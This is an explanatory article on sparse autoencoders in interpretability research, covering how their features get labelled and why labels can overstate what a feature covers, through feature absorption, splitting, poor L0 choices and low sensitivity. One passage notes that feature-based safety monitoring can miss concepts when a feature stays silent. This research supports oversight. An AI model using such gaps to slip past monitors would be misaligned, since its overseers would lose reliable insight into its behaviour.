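# Overly specific and sensitive features in sparse autoencoders, and how they mislead interpretation

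## How sparse autoencoder features are learned, labelled and used

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. That activity is a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning. The SAE represents it with a very large set of units, of which only a fairly small number are active at a time. Researchers call each unit a feature. They look at the texts on which a feature is active and give it a short label, such as "Golden Gate Bridge" or "harmful request", and most people work with that label from then on.

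A feature is overly specific when it covers only a narrow part of the concept its label names. For example, a feature labelled "harmful request" may respond only to one kind of harmful request, or only to the wording of one dataset. Other features respond to sensitive content, such as a patient's race or somebody's phone number, and mislabelling them can lead to false claims about how a model treats people. Understanding how such labels pass inspection requires knowing how an SAE learns its features and how people and language models label them.

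### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer computes a vector of numbers called activations. SAEs often work on the residual stream, the vector to which each layer adds its output.

Many neurons, the single units in a network's layers, are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated properties of the input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) notes that it would be very convenient if each neuron matched one clean property instead.

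One likely cause is superposition. On this hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, a weighted combination of neurons. A space with many dimensions has room for many directions that barely overlap. Concepts still interfere with each other somewhat, but the scheme works when each concept is rare, because only a few are then present at once. If this is right, the directions are the units worth studying, and an SAE is meant to find them.

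### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has two layers. The first, the encoder, turns an activation vector *x* into a much longer vector with one entry for each feature:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

Here $W_{enc}$ is a matrix of learned weights, $b_{enc}$ is a vector of learned offsets, and $\sigma$ is a function that sets most entries to zero. The entry $f_i(x)$ is the activation of feature *i*, and the feature "fires" when this number is above zero. The second layer, the decoder, rebuilds the original vector from the active features:

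$$\hat{x} = b_{dec} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a column of the decoder's weight matrix and is the feature's direction in the model's activation space. Researchers add or subtract this direction to change the model's behaviour through that feature.

Training leaves the language model frozen, as *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) notes, and adjusts only the SAE's own weights so as to reduce a loss. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used this one, averaged over the training data:

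$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|_2$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which adds to the loss for every active feature in proportion to its strength. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much weight sparsity gets relative to accuracy. The penalty includes the factor $\|d_i\|_2$, the length of the direction, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and stretching the directions to match, without changing the reconstruction.

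An SAE's width is the number of features it has, and its L0 is the average number of features active on one token, so a lower L0 means a sparser code. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 131,072 features on a one-layer model. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models, and on average fewer than 300 features were active on a token. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on OpenAI's GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). Width can overstate how many features an SAE uses, since about 65% of the features in the 34-million-feature SAE did not fire once over ten million tokens.

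The main variants differ in the function $\sigma$ and in the penalty that goes with it.

- ReLU sets negative values to zero and leaves the rest alone, and needs a penalty like the one above to keep the code sparse.
- TopK keeps the *k* largest activations and zeroes the others, which fixes L0 directly and makes the penalty unnecessary.
- JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, applied to SAEs, zeroes everything below a learned threshold for each feature and penalises the number of active features instead of their summed strength.

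The choice of activation function affects which concepts an SAE can find. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* that a ReLU or JumpReLU feature is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, so it suits only concepts that such a boundary can separate from the rest. TopK activates the same number of features on every input, which is a poor fit when some concepts need many dimensions and others need one. On synthetic clusters of points, the SAEs failed in the expected cases. A model may therefore represent a concept even if a given SAE has no separate feature for it.

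### What the loss leaves out

The training loss penalizes reconstruction error and active features, with no reference to human concepts. The vectors being reconstructed come from whatever text the researchers chose, so training tends to produce the features that most reduce the loss on that text. It will tend to produce several narrow features instead of one for "threats" if they give a lower loss, which is the root of what researchers call feature splitting and feature absorption.

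Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature per token could reconstruct every vector perfectly by having a feature for each possible point. It would score as well as possible on both reconstruction and sparsity, but its features would be useless for interpretation. Real SAEs are far from this limit, but the example shows why a lower loss doesn't guarantee better concepts. Templeton and colleagues found that low loss tends to go with interpretable features, but they still call it "only a proxy for what we actually care about".

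The features an SAE learns also depend on the text it is trained on. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran two SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 9B model over ten million tokens of a general text collection. About 30% of features fired fewer than 200 times in the SAE with 131,000 features, compared with only about 10% in the one with 16,000. On text closer to the SAEs' training data, the wider SAE's share fell to 15%. They took this to mean that the wider SAE had learned more features specific to its dataset. That seems plausible, although a wider SAE would also be expected to have more features for things that are merely rare.

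### How a feature gets its label

Nobody can read through millions of features, so a language model usually writes the labels. The pipeline of Paulo and colleagues, for example, has three steps.

First, they run the model and its SAE over a large body of text and record where each feature fires. Second, they take 40 short passages on which the feature fired, mark the tokens where it did, and ask a language model to describe what the passages have in common, which gives the label. They estimate that this step would cost about $200 for a million features. Third, they score the label by giving it to a language model with further passages and asking it to predict the feature's behaviour on them.

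A scoring model can test a feature's label in several ways. In simulation, the older method, it uses the label to predict how strongly the feature fires on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. In detection, it predicts which whole passages make the feature fire. In fuzzing, it predicts whether the tokens marked in a passage are the ones on which the feature fires. Paulo and colleagues compared these scores with human ratings of 81 labels. Fuzzing agreed best with the ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, and detection reached 0.59.

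The label depends heavily on which passages are used in the second step. Traditionally, these are the top-activating examples, the texts on which the feature fires most strongly. Labels written from these are concise, but Paulo and colleagues found that they fail to predict many of the feature's weaker activations. Labels written from the whole range of activations can instead be too vague to mean much. Some researchers also show the labelling model texts on which the feature does not activate. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun et al., 2025) uses ten activating and ten non-activating documents. This should help prevent overly broad labels if some of the non-activating documents are close to the concept, since documents on unrelated subjects rule out very few possible labels.

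### Precision, recall and the missing passages

Precision and recall are standard measures of how well a feature matches a concept. Precision is the share of the feature's activations that belong to the concept, and recall is the share of the concept's instances on which the feature fires. A label is accurate only if both are high, but the usual inspection mostly tests precision.

In an invented example, a corpus of one million passages contains 1,000 threats of violence. A feature fires on 200 of them, all from the dialogue of crime novels, and on 10 passages that contain no threat.

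| | Feature fires | Feature is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 200 | 800 |
| No threat | 10 | 998,990 |

Precision is 95% (200 out of 210) and recall is 20% (200 out of 1,000). An analyst who opens the twenty top-activating examples finds that all of them are threats and labels the feature "threats of violence".

Automatic scoring would probably not catch the mistake. Suppose the scoring model receives 100 passages on which the feature fires and 100 random passages on which it doesn't. About 95 of the first hundred contain a threat, and the model correctly predicts that the feature fires on them. The 800 missed threats are spread among almost a million passages on which the feature doesn't fire, so a random hundred of these will contain 0.08 missed threats on average. The label therefore scores nearly 98%. A careful analyst might notice that all the examples come from novels, but to learn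 that the feature misses threats in emails, someone has to collect such threats and run them through the SAE.

The scoring literature applies "precision" and "recall" to the label as a predictor of the feature, so the terms are easy to reverse. Gao and colleagues discuss a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" has good recall because it predicts every one of those activations, but poor precision because it also predicts activations on every other "stop", where the unit doesn't fire. If the feature is instead treated as a detector of the concept "stop", it has high precision and low recall. They add that the problem gets worse as SAEs grow and their features become more specific.

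Real features show the same asymmetry. Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens in Bricken and colleagues' data, but 81% of the tokens on which their "Arabic script" feature fires. That share rises from 25% for the faintest activations to 98% for the strong ones, so the top examples overstate the feature's precision. Its recall is lower because it regularly fails to fire on the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article. A second feature fires there instead, so the model still represents the script, but anyone who watched only the first feature would miss those tokens. Bricken and colleagues could detect this because a computer can recognise Arabic characters automatically. Few concepts are so easy to recognise, and Templeton and colleagues say that they had trouble measuring the equivalent for more abstract features.

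Researchers can test a label by hand by trying the feature on cases chosen to break the label. Templeton and colleagues had a feature that fired on a misspelt variable name in Python. It also fired on the same bug in C and Scheme and on a division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in ordinary English. These results fit the label "errors in code" but rule out "typos" and "Python". They note that they have not shown that the feature covers every kind of error, and suspect that many other features also respond to code errors.

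### Two meanings of "sensitive"

The word "sensitive" has two unrelated uses in this field. Sensitive content means health information, personal data, harmful material and protected attributes such as race. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) defines feature sensitivity as the probability that a feature fires on texts similar to its activating examples. A feature for patients' race, for example, concerns sensitive content even if its feature sensitivity is low.

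Feature sensitivity is close to recall, but it starts from examples that activate the feature rather than from the concept in the label. If the invented threat feature fired on every new threat written in the style of a crime novel, its feature sensitivity would be near 100% while its recall stayed at 20%, and the label would be at fault. If it fired on only some of those new threats, for no visible reason, a better label might not help. Older papers, including those by Bricken and Templeton, use "sensitivity" for something nearer to recall.

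### What people do with the labels

Monitoring is the use most affected by low recall. Bricken and colleagues proposed watching a network for the activation of particular features, including ones relevant to safety. A high-precision feature is useful for this when it activates, but its inactivity is little evidence that the concept is absent unless someone has measured how often the feature misses it.

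Steering adds a feature's direction to the activations, or fixes the feature at a chosen value, to change what the model writes. When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. This result is evidence for the label that does not depend on the top examples, because it comes from contexts in which the feature was inactive. It is not evidence about recall, because a feature can produce a behaviour when amplified and still be inactive most of the time when the behaviour occurs without steering. Ablation, the removal of a feature, has the same limitation, since other features may still carry the same concept.

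In bias and safety audits, researchers look for features that suggest what a model uses to reach its answers. Templeton and colleagues found features connected with bias, deception and power-seeking, but warned against inferring much from their existence, since a model may represent the concept of lying without producing lies.

Researchers also use SAEs to study text data rather than the model. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) describe a procedure that finds features that predict an outcome, such as how many readers click on a headline, and offers their labels as hypotheses. They also review two large evaluations, one with 113 classification tasks and one with 500 concepts, in which SAEs did worse than simple baselines at detecting known concepts. In the second, prompting and finetuning also beat SAEs at steering. They argue that SAEs remain useful for discovering concepts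 nobody had thought to look for. Once a label has suggested a concept, researchers can annotate the data for that concept directly and discard the feature, so an unreliable feature need not make the result unreliable. This is a good defence of the method when researchers do annotate the data, but it does not apply when they audit a dataset and report the label itself as the finding.

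## First-letter features: why sparsity rewards narrowness

Features become more specific as SAEs get wider. Bricken and colleagues saw this in 2023 when they compared SAEs of several widths for the same model. The SAE with 512 features had one feature for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of letters and digits, and this feature seemed to fire on every token of such strings. The SAE with 4,096 features had three base64 features, and the one with 16,384 had many more, a pattern the researchers called feature splitting.

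A feature studied as a base64 feature didn't fire on all base64 strings, which prompted a closer look at how base64 was split across three features. One fired mostly on letters, one mostly on digits, and one on strings that decode to readable text. Separating letters from digits follows from how the model splits text into tokens. Neighbouring digits always share a token, so a token made of digits can't be followed by one that starts with a digit, and the model can use this in its predictions.

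Other features split by subject. The 512-feature SAE had a feature for the word "the" in mathematical prose, which made words like "denominator" and "theorem" more likely to come next. The 16,384-feature SAE had one for machine learning texts, which raised the probability of "dataset" and "classifier", and another for abstract algebra, which raised the probability of "quotient" and "subgroup". The narrower features therefore matched real differences in the model's predictions.

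Later work, beginning with an experiment on spelling, has made it hard to defend a conjecture by Bricken and colleagues. They suggested that an SAE of unlimited width would find an ideal set of "true features", and that smaller SAEs return a less specific summary of that set. If so, splitting would be mostly a matter of resolution, and an analyst could choose a coarse or fine SAE to suit the task.

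### The first-letter task

Splitting does little harm if the narrow features together cover the broad concept and the analyst can find all of them. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) tests whether this holds for the first letter of a word, a concept that a computer can check without error. Each prompt gives the model a few words with their first letters, then asks for the first letter of a new word. Google's Gemma 2 2B model does this well for both short and long tokens. The researchers ran the residual stream activations at the new word through SAEs with widths of about 16,000 and 65,000 from Gemma Scope, an open collection from Google DeepMind.

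They also trained linear probes to check whether the activations contained the first letter at all, using 80% of the tokens for training and the rest for testing. A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes a yes-or-no output from a weighted sum of the activations. The probe serves as the ground truth. If it correctly classifies a word as starting with S, the information was there for the SAE to represent, and a "starts with S" feature that does not activate on that word has missed it.

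For each letter, they then chose the feature whose encoder direction had the highest cosine similarity to the probe's direction. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Usually one feature, or at most a couple, stood out clearly, so there was little doubt about which feature an analyst would have labelled "starts with S", for example.

None of the SAEs matched the probes. Their first-letter features had high precision and low recall when L0 was low, and the reverse when L0 was high. F1, a score that combines precision and recall, was best on average at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second. Results differed greatly between letters, and rare ones like Z did best at the lowest L0.

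### Silent on "short"

Feature 6510 in one of the layer 3 SAEs looks like a good "starts with S" feature. It fires on most words that start with S and reaches an F1 of 0.81. But it doesn't fire on "short", although the probe classifies the word correctly and the model can spell it. Feature 1085 fires instead. It responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants of the word, and anyone who looked at its top-activating examples would label it "short".

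To find out which feature carried the first letter here, Chanin and colleagues ablated each feature in turn by setting it to zero. They measured the change in the model's score for the correct letter relative to the average score for the other letters. Ablating feature 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, and no other feature changed it by as much as 0.5. They then removed only the part of feature 1085 that points in the probe's direction and repeated the ablation. The feature no longer had a significant effect, so that part had carried the first letter information.

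The "starts with S" component of feature 1085 is easy to overlook because the feature's cosine similarity with the probe is only 0.12, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But feature 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short" as feature 6510 does on other words, so it adds roughly the same amount of "starts with S" to the activations. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. The general feature doesn't fire on one word, and the feature for that word supplies the first-letter information instead.

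To measure how common absorption is, they repeated the analysis automatically for every letter:

1. They find the features that together detect the letter. This is often a single feature, but in one SAE "L" had split into a feature for lowercase and a feature for uppercase. They count an extra feature if it raises the F1 of a probe trained on the features by more than 0.03.
2. They collect the words that the original probe classifies correctly but on which all of these features are silent.
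3. They estimate the effect of ablating each active feature on the model's answer.
4. They count a case of absorption if the feature with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect is larger than the next one by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words that the probe correctly assigns to the letter. It was higher in wider SAEs and at lower L0, varied widely between letters, and showed no clear pattern across layers. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and a few they trained on two other small models. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports a rate of 0.49, measured with the same approach, for a standard Gemma 2 2B SAE with an L0 of 40.

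Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds in these rules by looking at examples, but say that moderately different values would work as well. The measure probably underestimates the rate, because it leaves out cases where several features share the role or where the main feature still fires weakly. It also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because around layer 18 the model copies the letter to the position where it will write its answer. After that, ablating a feature at the original word has little effect.

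Absorption also affects attempts to control the model. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the model's answer by switching off the feature for the correct letter and switching on one for another letter. In layers 7 to 9, the best SAEs produced a substantial change on average, but the edit worked completely on some words and not at all on others. It also worked better with narrower SAEs. An analyst who tested only a few words could easily have concluded that the feature controls the first letter in general.

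### The saving from a merged feature

Training favours this arrangement because of the loss function. Let $p$ be the direction for the parent concept "starts with S" and $c$ the direction for the child concept "the word *short*". Suppose both have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. An ordinary S-word then has the activation vector $p$, and "short" has $p + c$.

An SAE with two features can represent both vectors exactly in two different ways. It can have a feature for $p$ and a feature for $c$, which is what an analyst would want. Alternatively, it can keep the feature for $p$ but replace the other with a merged feature that points along $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$. Dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ gives the merged direction a length of 1, so the feature has to fire at $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ to rebuild $p + c$. The costs on the word "short" are:

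| | Separate features | Merged feature |
|---|---|---|
| Activation of the "starts with S" feature | 1 | 0 |
| Activation of the "short" feature | 1 | 1.41 |
| Active features | 2 | 1 |
| L1 penalty (sum of activations) | 2 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

On all other S-words, the two SAEs have the same sparsity penalty. The merged version therefore has a lower penalty overall, provided that the "starts with S" feature doesn't fire on "short". A single layer is enough to achieve this. If the encoder weights for that feature are $p - c$, an ordinary S-word gives $(p - c) \cdot p = 1$, and "short" gives $(p - c) \cdot (p + c) = 0$. In effect, the feature now detects words that start with S except "short".

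The L1 penalty also favors the child's feature taking over all of the parent's direction rather than part of it. If the child's feature takes over a fraction $\delta$, the penalty on "short" is $(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$, which falls steadily from 2 at $\delta = 0$ to 1.41 at $\delta = 1$.

The figure of 1.41 depends on either fixing the length of a feature's direction at 1 or including that length in the penalty, as Templeton and colleagues do. In Chanin and colleagues' proof, the merged direction can be longer than 1 without increasing the penalty, so the penalty falls from 2 to 1. The conclusion is the same, but the penalty falls by more than it would under the other two approaches.

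The other assumptions are that the two concepts always have the same strength, that the child never occurs without the parent, and that nothing else interferes. Chanin and colleagues checked some of these by training small SAEs on artificial data whose true concepts they knew. When four concepts occurred independently, an SAE with four features recovered all of them. When one concept occurred only together with another, the parent's feature did not activate whenever the child was present, as the arithmetic predicts.

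Relaxing the assumptions made absorption partial. With some variation in the parent's strength, its feature still fired when both concepts were present, but at 0.22 instead of 1, and it did not fire when the parent was somewhat weaker than usual. When the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, the parent's feature fired at 0.67 when both were present. Absorption therefore doesn't require a perfect hierarchy, but the closer the concepts are to one, the more weakly the parent's feature fires when both are present.

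Absorption also occurs without an L1 penalty. In a TopK SAE, merging two features frees one of the *k* active features to reduce the error elsewhere. Chanin and colleagues saw clear absorption in an SAE of this kind.

The arithmetic also suggests why wider SAEs have more absorption. An SAE can have a merged feature for "short" only if it has a feature to spare for that word, and wider SAEs can spare features for more words. Since the total saving grows with how often the child concept occurs, the gaps should tend to fall on fairly common instances of a concept. An auditor might otherwise assume that the cases a feature misses are rare and odd.

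### Beyond spelling

First letters are close to a worst case, because every occurrence of "short" starts with S and a feature for a single word is easy to learn. "Harmful request" doesn't divide so neatly into subtypes, so we shouldn't expect a rate near 0.49 for it. But Bussmann and colleagues found the same pattern with a concept based on meaning when they trained SAEs of different widths on a small model of children's stories. In the SAE with 300 features, one feature fired on "she", "her", "girl" and female names such as Lily and Sue. In the SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own feature.

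An analyst who relied on the wider SAE's general feature to study how the model treats female characters would have missed every mention of Lily. The researchers picked out this one example, so it shows that such gaps occur but gives little evidence of how often.

An SAE can also merge features that aren't parent and child. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE can represent these with six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, so that a blue square activates two. With nine features, it can have one for every combination, and a blue square activates only one. The sparsity penalty favours the nine, even though colour and shape are independent and the combinations add no information.

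### Is there a right width?

Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs of any width find basic units, meaning a unique and complete set of features that don't divide into smaller ones. They worked mainly with SAEs of widths from 768 to 98,304 for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model.

One test for completeness is to move features from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measure the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the feature contains something the smaller SAE lacked. If it rises, the feature duplicates information the smaller SAE already represented. The test found both kinds of feature. Of the 1,536 features in the larger SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the 768-feature SAE, including one for the phrase "make sure". Small SAEs therefore miss some concepts altogether, whereas the 2023 conjecture suggested they were just coarser summaries.

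One way to test whether features divide further is to train a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. Trained on a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 features, this "meta-SAE" describes each feature as a combination of about four more general components on average. For example, it split a feature for Albert Einstein into components for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The capital-E component suggests that the Einstein feature also encodes the first letter of the name, which fits the spelling experiment.

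The components were at least somewhat meaningful, since a language model given only their labels picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the meta-SAE explained only about 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, leaving much of what makes a feature specific unexplained. The study also covers just two language models and no very large SAEs. It provides good evidence that the widths tested don't give basic units, but weaker evidence that no width could.

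They advise trying several widths and using the one that suits the task. A wide SAE may have an excellent feature for Einstein and a poor one for scientists, and the poor one can look fine on its own. Someone checking a label can quickly look for gaps by comparing the feature with its counterpart in a narrower SAE, as the example of Lily shows.

### When L0 is too low

Setting L0 too low causes a related problem. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) shows that if an SAE is allowed fewer active features than there are concepts present, its features start to mix concepts that tend to occur together. In absorption, a specific feature takes on the direction of a parent concept, but this mixing can happen between any two correlated concepts.

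They first built artificial data with five concepts, of which two were present on average. One concept was positively correlated with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. They then started another SAE from the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8, and training moved it away from that solution. Its features for the other four concepts each picked up some of the direction of the concept they were all correlated with. When they made the correlations negative, these features picked up a negative amount of that direction instead.

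In a larger example, the loss strongly favoured the wrong features. The data had 50 concepts, with 11 present on average, and the SAE had an L0 of 5. The trained SAE reached a reconstruction error of 2.73, while an SAE built by hand with the correct directions, and limited to the same L0, had an error of 4.88. Researchers often compare SAEs by reconstruction error at a given L0, and by that standard they would have rejected the correct one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that, under the assumptions of their model, the correct solution isn't even a local minimum when L0 is too low, which is why starting training from that solution didn't help.

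In these experiments, too high an L0 also produced mixed features but left many correct, whereas too low an L0 affected every feature. An SAE that started with too high an L0 still learned the correct features once the L0 was lowered to the right value during training, but one that started too low did not fully recover.

Nobody knows the true number of active concepts in a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect measure, the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions. It rises when features contain parts of the same concepts, because those features point in more similar directions. In the artificial data, the average was lowest at the correct L0. In SAEs with 32,768 features for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply below an L0 of about 200. Small groups of features were also most useful for classification at around that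 value, across more than 100 tasks. Because many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most SAEs in use are too sparse.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that their measure is better at ruling out a bad L0 than at finding the best one, because for some SAEs it stays almost flat over a wide range. Their value of 200 is also well above the 25 to 100 at which the first-letter features had their best F1. The two results are hard to compare directly, since the first-letter result concerns single features for one task and theirs concerns groups of features over many tasks. Both might also be right, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that the same L0 can be too high for some features and too low for others, and the differences between letters in the spelling experiment also suggest this.

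Mixed features are a particular problem for steering. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a "French poetry" feature that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter" because the two rarely occur together. The label could accurately describe the top-activating examples, but adding the feature's direction to the activations would also subtract some of the "Harry Potter" direction. They suspect this helps explain why steering with SAEs often gives disappointing results, though they didn't test it.

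### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann and colleagues propose a change to the training that makes absorption more expensive. A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, contains several smaller SAEs. In their main experiment, the full SAE has 65,536 features, and training also requires the first 2,048, the first 6,144, the first 14,336 and the first 30,720 to reconstruct the activations on their own. The loss adds up the errors of all five reconstructions:

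$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \|x - \hat{x}_{m}\|_2^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features. (The full loss has a further term that keeps features from going permanently silent.)

The example of "short" shows why this works. Suppose that "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 features and "short" comes much later. The smallest SAE then contains the parent feature but not the child. If the parent fires on "short", the reconstruction leaves out $c$, with a squared error of 1. If the parent doesn't fire, the reconstruction leaves out $p + c$, with a squared error of 2. The same increase in error occurs in every nested SAE that contains the parent but not the child. It doesn't occur if both features first appear in the same nested SAE, so some absorption probably remains.

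Bussmann and colleagues compared Matryoshka SAEs with several other types on Gemma 2 2B. The closest comparison is with BatchTopK, a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active features instead of the number on each token. At an L0 of 40, the results were:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per letter | 3 | 1 |
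| Variance in activations explained | 72% | 70% |
| Training time | Baseline | About 50% longer |

The Matryoshka SAEs greatly reduced absorption with only a small loss in reconstruction. They were also better at separating concepts that are correlated in the data, such as gender and profession. On most measures they stayed stable or improved as width grew, while other types of SAE often got worse. In the children's stories, a Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features had separate features for Lily and Sue, and its general feature for female words didn't have the gaps.

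Bussmann and colleagues used the usual method to score automatic labels for 1,000 features from each SAE. The Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs had about the same average score, despite a tenfold difference in first-letter absorption. First-letter features are only a small part of any SAE, so this doesn't prove that the scores miss absorption in general, but it does show that a good average score can't rule absorption out.

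*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nested training doesn't guarantee the same features from one training run to the next, or at different levels of sparsity. The large gain also comes from a spelling test with a strict hierarchy, the kind of structure nesting is meant to preserve. Tian and colleagues found that feature sensitivity falls as SAEs get wider, including Matryoshka SAEs, so a feature can still miss texts that closely resemble the ones it fires on.

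## The watermelon feature: clear labels that miss similar text

A simple program can check a word's first letter, but it can't check for most of the concepts used as feature labels, such as neuroscience or harmful requests. Suppose researchers use the label to decide which texts a feature should fire on. If it doesn't fire on one of them, the feature may be unreliable or the label may be wrong.

### Word patterns and filtered text

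Gao and colleagues replaced the label with a pattern of words. They used an improved version of Neuron to Graph, which starts with a passage that makes the feature fire and looks for the shortest ending that still makes it fire at least half as strongly. It then swaps individual tokens in that ending for padding. If the feature still fires, that position becomes a wildcard that any token can fill.

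Researchers can search a corpus for a pattern like this and count how often the feature fires on the matches. Gao and colleagues describe one feature that fired on 97% of the places its patterns predicted, although the patterns accounted for only 56% of its activations. For another feature, the figures were 6% and 5%, so the patterns had captured almost nothing about it. The method takes little compute but can describe only very simple features. It also works better on narrow ones. Features were easiest to describe in wide SAEs with few active features, which helps an analyst who wants an exact description but not one who wants a feature for a whole concept.

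Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a test of whether features fire on ordinary text that contains the concept in their label. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens from 0 to 10 for their relevance to each of four concepts: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions. Templeton and colleagues had presented the features for these concepts as clear examples. Too few snippets concerned the bridge to test its feature, but the other three features failed to fire on most of the snippets where their concept was present, even though firing on a single token would have counted.

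The brain sciences feature, for example, didn't fire anywhere in a passage that Claude rated 10, about molecules that stop nerve fibres from growing through a scar. The tourist attractions feature missed a description of Angkor Wat. The transit feature missed a forum discussion that Claude rated 9, about ring roads and tunnel-boring machines, though not everyone would call that transit.

Some other features had better recall. One that responds to the history of tourist attractions fired on every snippet rated 9 or 10 for that concept. For brain sciences, the feature with the highest recall seemed to respond to descriptions of experimental methods in human studies, so it was less precise. Another fired near the word "brain", often where the original feature did not. The model may represent a broad topic with several features, though the researchers could not account for every clear instance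 this way.

Anthropic asks readers to treat these results as preliminary. The test also can't distinguish a bad feature from a bad label. Claude rated the brain snippets against the phrase "Discussions of neuroscience and related academic research on brains or minds", which may be broader than the feature.

### Ten new texts about watermelons

Tian and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving out the label. They illustrate their method with a feature that fires on mentions of watermelon. Its activating examples include a Densuke watermelon priced at $600, a pregnant woman's craving and an eating competition at a birthday party. A language model uses these examples to write similar texts, such as a sorbet recipe, a sentence about Oklahoma's state vegetable and one about somebody who ate 9.1 pounds of watermelon in one sitting. Anyone who had seen the examples would expect the feature to fire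 on the new texts too. The feature's sensitivity is the fraction of new texts on which it fires, so a feature that fires on seven out of ten scores 0.7.

For each feature, they search two million tokens of text and collect 15 activating examples: the ten strongest, and five drawn at random with a bias towards stronger activations. Each example contains the token where the feature fires and the ten tokens on either side. They give OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini these examples with the activating tokens marked, and it writes ten new texts in a single response. They instruct it to keep whatever the examples have in common and change only what differs between them.

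In early trials, Tian and colleagues found that adding an automatic label to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. They think this is because some labels are too general. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives an example from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes labels for SAE features. The feature was labeled as responding to web development instructions, but texts written from that label didn't activate it at all. It responded instead to code in Dart, a programming language. Another feature had the label "third-person singular verbs" but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

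Those two cases come from a demonstration of a new labelling method, so they are probably worse than average. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a broader but informal check, in which language models turned a sample of labels into search patterns. About half the labels predicted their features almost perfectly, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

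### Good scores, low sensitivity

The main results come from a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million features and an L0 of 107, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 features, of which 2,061 met their conditions for testing. Most of these had high sensitivity, but their scores covered the whole range from 0 to 1.

They also gave each feature an automated interpretability score, based on how well its label predicts where it fires. Of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9, 82 (about 1 in 16) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning they missed at least half of the similar texts, and 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less.

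Other common measures predict sensitivity poorly. Its correlation with the interpretability score was only 0.24, and it had almost no correlation with how often a feature fires (−0.06) or with how closely the feature's direction matches that of its nearest neighbour (0.06). Features with high sensitivity but low interpretability scores usually looked interpretable on inspection, so much of that disagreement seems to come from errors in the automated score.

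Some of the 82 features may be more sensitive than their low scores suggest, because ten texts give only a rough estimate. If each text is an independent trial, a feature with a true sensitivity of 0.7 will score 0.5 or less about 15% of the time. The 23 lowest scores are harder to explain by chance, since even a feature with a true sensitivity of 0.5 would score that low only about 5% of the time.

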